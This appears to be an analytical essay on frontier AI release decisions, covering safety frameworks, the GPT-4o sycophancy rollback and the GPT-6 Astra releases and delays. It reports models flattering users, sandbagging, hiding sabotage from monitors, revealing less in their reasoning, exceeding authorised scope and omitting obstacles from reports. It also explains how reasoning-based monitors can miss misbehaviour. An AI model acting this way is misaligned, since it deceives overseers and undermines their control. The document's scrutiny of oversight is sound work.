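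Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how a developer might turn the Code's safety chapter into a company policy. The framework's imaginary developer always assesses the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines tiers of capability and the mitigations each tier requires. A model reaches one of the cyber tiers when it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

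In METR's example, a developer goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Otherwise, it adds mitigations and assesses the risk again. With some exceptions, it repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. It also gives outside evaluators versions of its models with minimal safety mitigations, so they can measure the baseline themselves. METR doesn't believe that these practices would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

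| Policy | What the company measures | What counts as enough | Who decides | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability without refusals, then how well the safeguards work | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | More tests, stronger safeguards or a restricted release |
| Anthropic | Capabilities, threats and mitigations together | An acceptable overall risk | Anthropic | Possible delay, without the old commitment to pause |
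| Google DeepMind | Whether a model has reached a critical level | An adequate safety case | An internal governance body | Possible hold on release or development |
| EU Code, as METR applies it | Each large-scale risk, with outside evaluators | Acceptable risk with a safety margin | The company, under a regulator's supervision | More mitigation and a new assessment |

Only the last row involves an authority that can overrule the company. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

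OpenAI covers its duties under EU and Californian law in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model that passes one may still need work to pass the other.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that new laws increasingly use these policies to hold companies to account. This will work only if outsiders can tell when a company has broken its policy, which is hard when the test is whether safeguards are sufficient.

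### Options between release and refusal

A company with mixed evidence can release only part of the product. In the earlier residual risk example, 200 would-be attackers made ten attempts each against the new safeguards, with an expected 1.3 serious harms a year. Suppose the company instead removes the dangerous function from the public version and gives it only to vetted users. If four of the 200 attackers get through the vetting and meet no safeguards, expected harms fall to 4 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.04 a year. Restricting access can therefore reduce risk far more than improving the refusal rate. The 0.04 estimate is probably too low, though, because the attackers who get past vetting are likely to be the most capable.

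Legitimate users lose out when a company restricts access or removes a feature. A staged rollout is easier on them because they only have to wait, but it helps only if the company watches the first users closely and is willing to stop the rollout.

Extra monitoring lets more people use the full product, but it requires more computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20% more and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

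Delaying a release reduces the risk afterward only if the company uses the time to improve something. Withdrawing a model works only if it is hosted, in which case the company can replace it within hours.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn after three days

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

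OpenAI's before-and-after tests did not measure sycophancy, so the only warning came from testers' impressions. The company gave more weight to its favourable test results. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block future launches over such problems even when the evidence was only qualitative.

### GPT-6 Astra, released with restricted cyber functions

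In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing its own model over cyber concerns.

OpenAI then tested what Astra could do. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

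On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Much of the published evidence for the safeguards came from comparing Astra with Sol, which had refused fewer cyber jailbreaks and exceeded its authorised scope more often. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cyber functions. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

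The decision to release the model generally was based partly on measurements of its mitigations, although a comparison with an older model can't isolate their effect. The decision to restrict cyber functions was based more on general caution. That restriction would make sense at almost any refusal rate, because one successful attacker with those functions could do enormous damage.

Some of the evidence was unfavourable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI responded that these results came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half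 as often as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

That is encouraging, but the two findings are not independent. If a monitor relies partly on a model's reasoning and the new model's reasoning reveals less, the monitor will flag fewer tasks even if the model's behaviour stays the same. OpenAI could test for this by having people or a second monitor review a sample of unflagged tasks from both models, looking only at the models' actions.

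It is also unclear which standard Astra met. The 2025 policy calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached that level, but Constantin reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller projects under stricter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August. Its September announcement says the safeguards must cover misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model, but gives no pass mark for either. OpenAI may have set pass marks internally, but readers who can't see them can't judge whether Astra's improvement was enough.

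### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said it did this because the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

OpenAI based its decision to halt the rollout on test results but published no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared release to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said the public information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but warned that training a model to do better on the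 tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem. He wanted evidence of improvement beyond those tests.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI rated it Critical for cyber and High for biology. It was the company's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, meaning roughly that it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. According to thezvi, OpenAI planned to offer the version with fewer cyber refusals only to a smaller group that it had approved separately. OpenAI released Astra after partly repairing the regression in jailbreak resistance.

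The published alignment results make it hard to see why GPT-6.2 passed when GPT-6.1 failed, because GPT-6.2 left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. This seems to be one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have decided its monitoring could handle it. Publishing the failure rates of all three models on the same test would have settled the question.

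The release therefore seems to have rested on fixes whose effects were measured, tighter access, and a judgement that the remaining faults were tolerable. That could well be reasonable, but it doesn't show that the problem with GPT-6.1 had gone away.

### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing several delays made for different reasons. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring.

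Anthropic measured its classifiers against a standard, found that they fell short, and paused model releases until it could improve the classifiers. It reported neither the standard nor the classifiers' score, so its readers have the same problem as OpenAI's readers.

Separately, Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News reports that Amodei called this six-week delay a proactive step and not a response to a security or safety risk. The company would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that protect model weights better. Johnson's article reports a six-week delay to the model's release, while Scripps News and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* report a delay to its training. The difference matters because a delay in training isn't evidence that any particular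 mitigation failed.

Amodei said the delay could last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. A before-and-after test could give that decision a firm basis, provided the company decides in advance which results would satisfy it. Otherwise, Anthropic could count anything from a rebuilt classifier to a month of hard work as satisfactory progress.

### Developers grading their own work

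In all these cases, the company that wanted to sell the model also chose the tests and judged the results. Barez argues that such decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process and calls for independent oversight. A developer can run honest tests and still favour itself in small ways, for example by looking harder for grading errors when a score is bad than when it is good.

OpenAI replies that it works with outside assessors, summarises their findings in system cards and supports them in publishing more. But the assessors publish their detailed work only after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Some review is necessary, because a report could reveal how to get past a safeguard. Letting assessors publish their overall verdict without the company's approval would be more reassuring. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI also promises outside tests only where it thinks they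 are warranted and suitable testers are available.

Outsiders can find weaknesses that a company has missed, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards. But SecureBio could find them only because OpenAI gave it access to the model with the classifiers turned off.

But outside evaluators don't always agree. On biology, thezvi reports that OpenAI's tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found both gains and regressions. On cyber, the UK AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier, but the security company Irregular found no improvement. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some biology tests and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). That is speculation, but the disagreement is a good reason to base safeguards on the highest credible result. OpenAI's policy already recommends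 a conservative upper estimate when sandbagging could distort a test.

Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, what it calls "employee-like access". METR has also reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. The review shows that outsiders can check sensitive claims, but it covered the speed of development, not whether any mitigation worked, and Anthropic had contracted METR to do it. Amodei himself wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

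Anyone can compare published forecasts, like those from OpenAI's deployment simulations, with the failure rates the company reports later. But only OpenAI has the user data, and a change of method has already prevented one fair comparison. An outside auditor could keep the original forecast and method on file, then use that method to grade a random sample of conversations after release.

### Thresholds that move

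A company that sets its own limits can also change them. OpenAI replaced its ban on releasing models above medium risk before any of its models had exceeded that level. It was rewriting its policy again as Astra approached the Critical threshold. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. Critics can reasonably question whether a limit is useful if the company revises it when it starts to affect decisions.

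OpenAI replies that these policies have to change as the science does. In August it told Constantin's outlet and others that most of its framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. That is plausible, since nobody in 2023 had much experience of testing agents that can attack a company's network. Some revisions also make a policy stricter. But a good reason to revise a policy doesn't justify applying the new version to a model already waiting for release. A company could answer most of this objection by judging that model under both versions and publishing both results.

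OpenAI's 2025 policy also allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The argument is that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, find that adjusting its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

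These conditions are useful, but the last is weak by itself. If a competitor blocked 50% of dangerous requests, a company that had blocked 95% could drop to 51% and still be more protective than the competitor. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and the company would estimate that risk itself. Two companies with such clauses could also lower their safeguards in response to other developers, each citing a real change in the market.

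Anthropic's revised policy raises a similar question about competitors. If one careful company pauses and the others carry on, the pause may do little except put less careful companies in the lead. This is the best argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but it's a much weaker argument for releasing a model whose safeguards have failed their tests, because that release would itself add a danger.

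### Commercial pressure

Delays cost these companies a lot of money. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and by the time of Amodei's essay its valuation had fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion.

Pressure can affect the tests as well as the decision. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation can make a test faster without making it worse, but it can't replace several weeks of expert red-teaming. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded in July 2026 the team responsible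 for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The recent delays are evidence that AI companies sometimes resist commercial pressure. OpenAI abandoned a planned release, and Anthropic held back products shortly after going public. But the evidence is one-sided, because companies announce the releases they postpone and rarely disclose that they released a model despite serious internal doubts. To judge how often companies yield to pressure, outsiders would need to see the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, including any that OpenAI's leadership rejected.

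People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for shared limits, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Common standards would keep careful developers from losing business to careless ones. This would remove much of the commercial argument for releasing early, provided that someone other than the developers decides what "sufficient" means.
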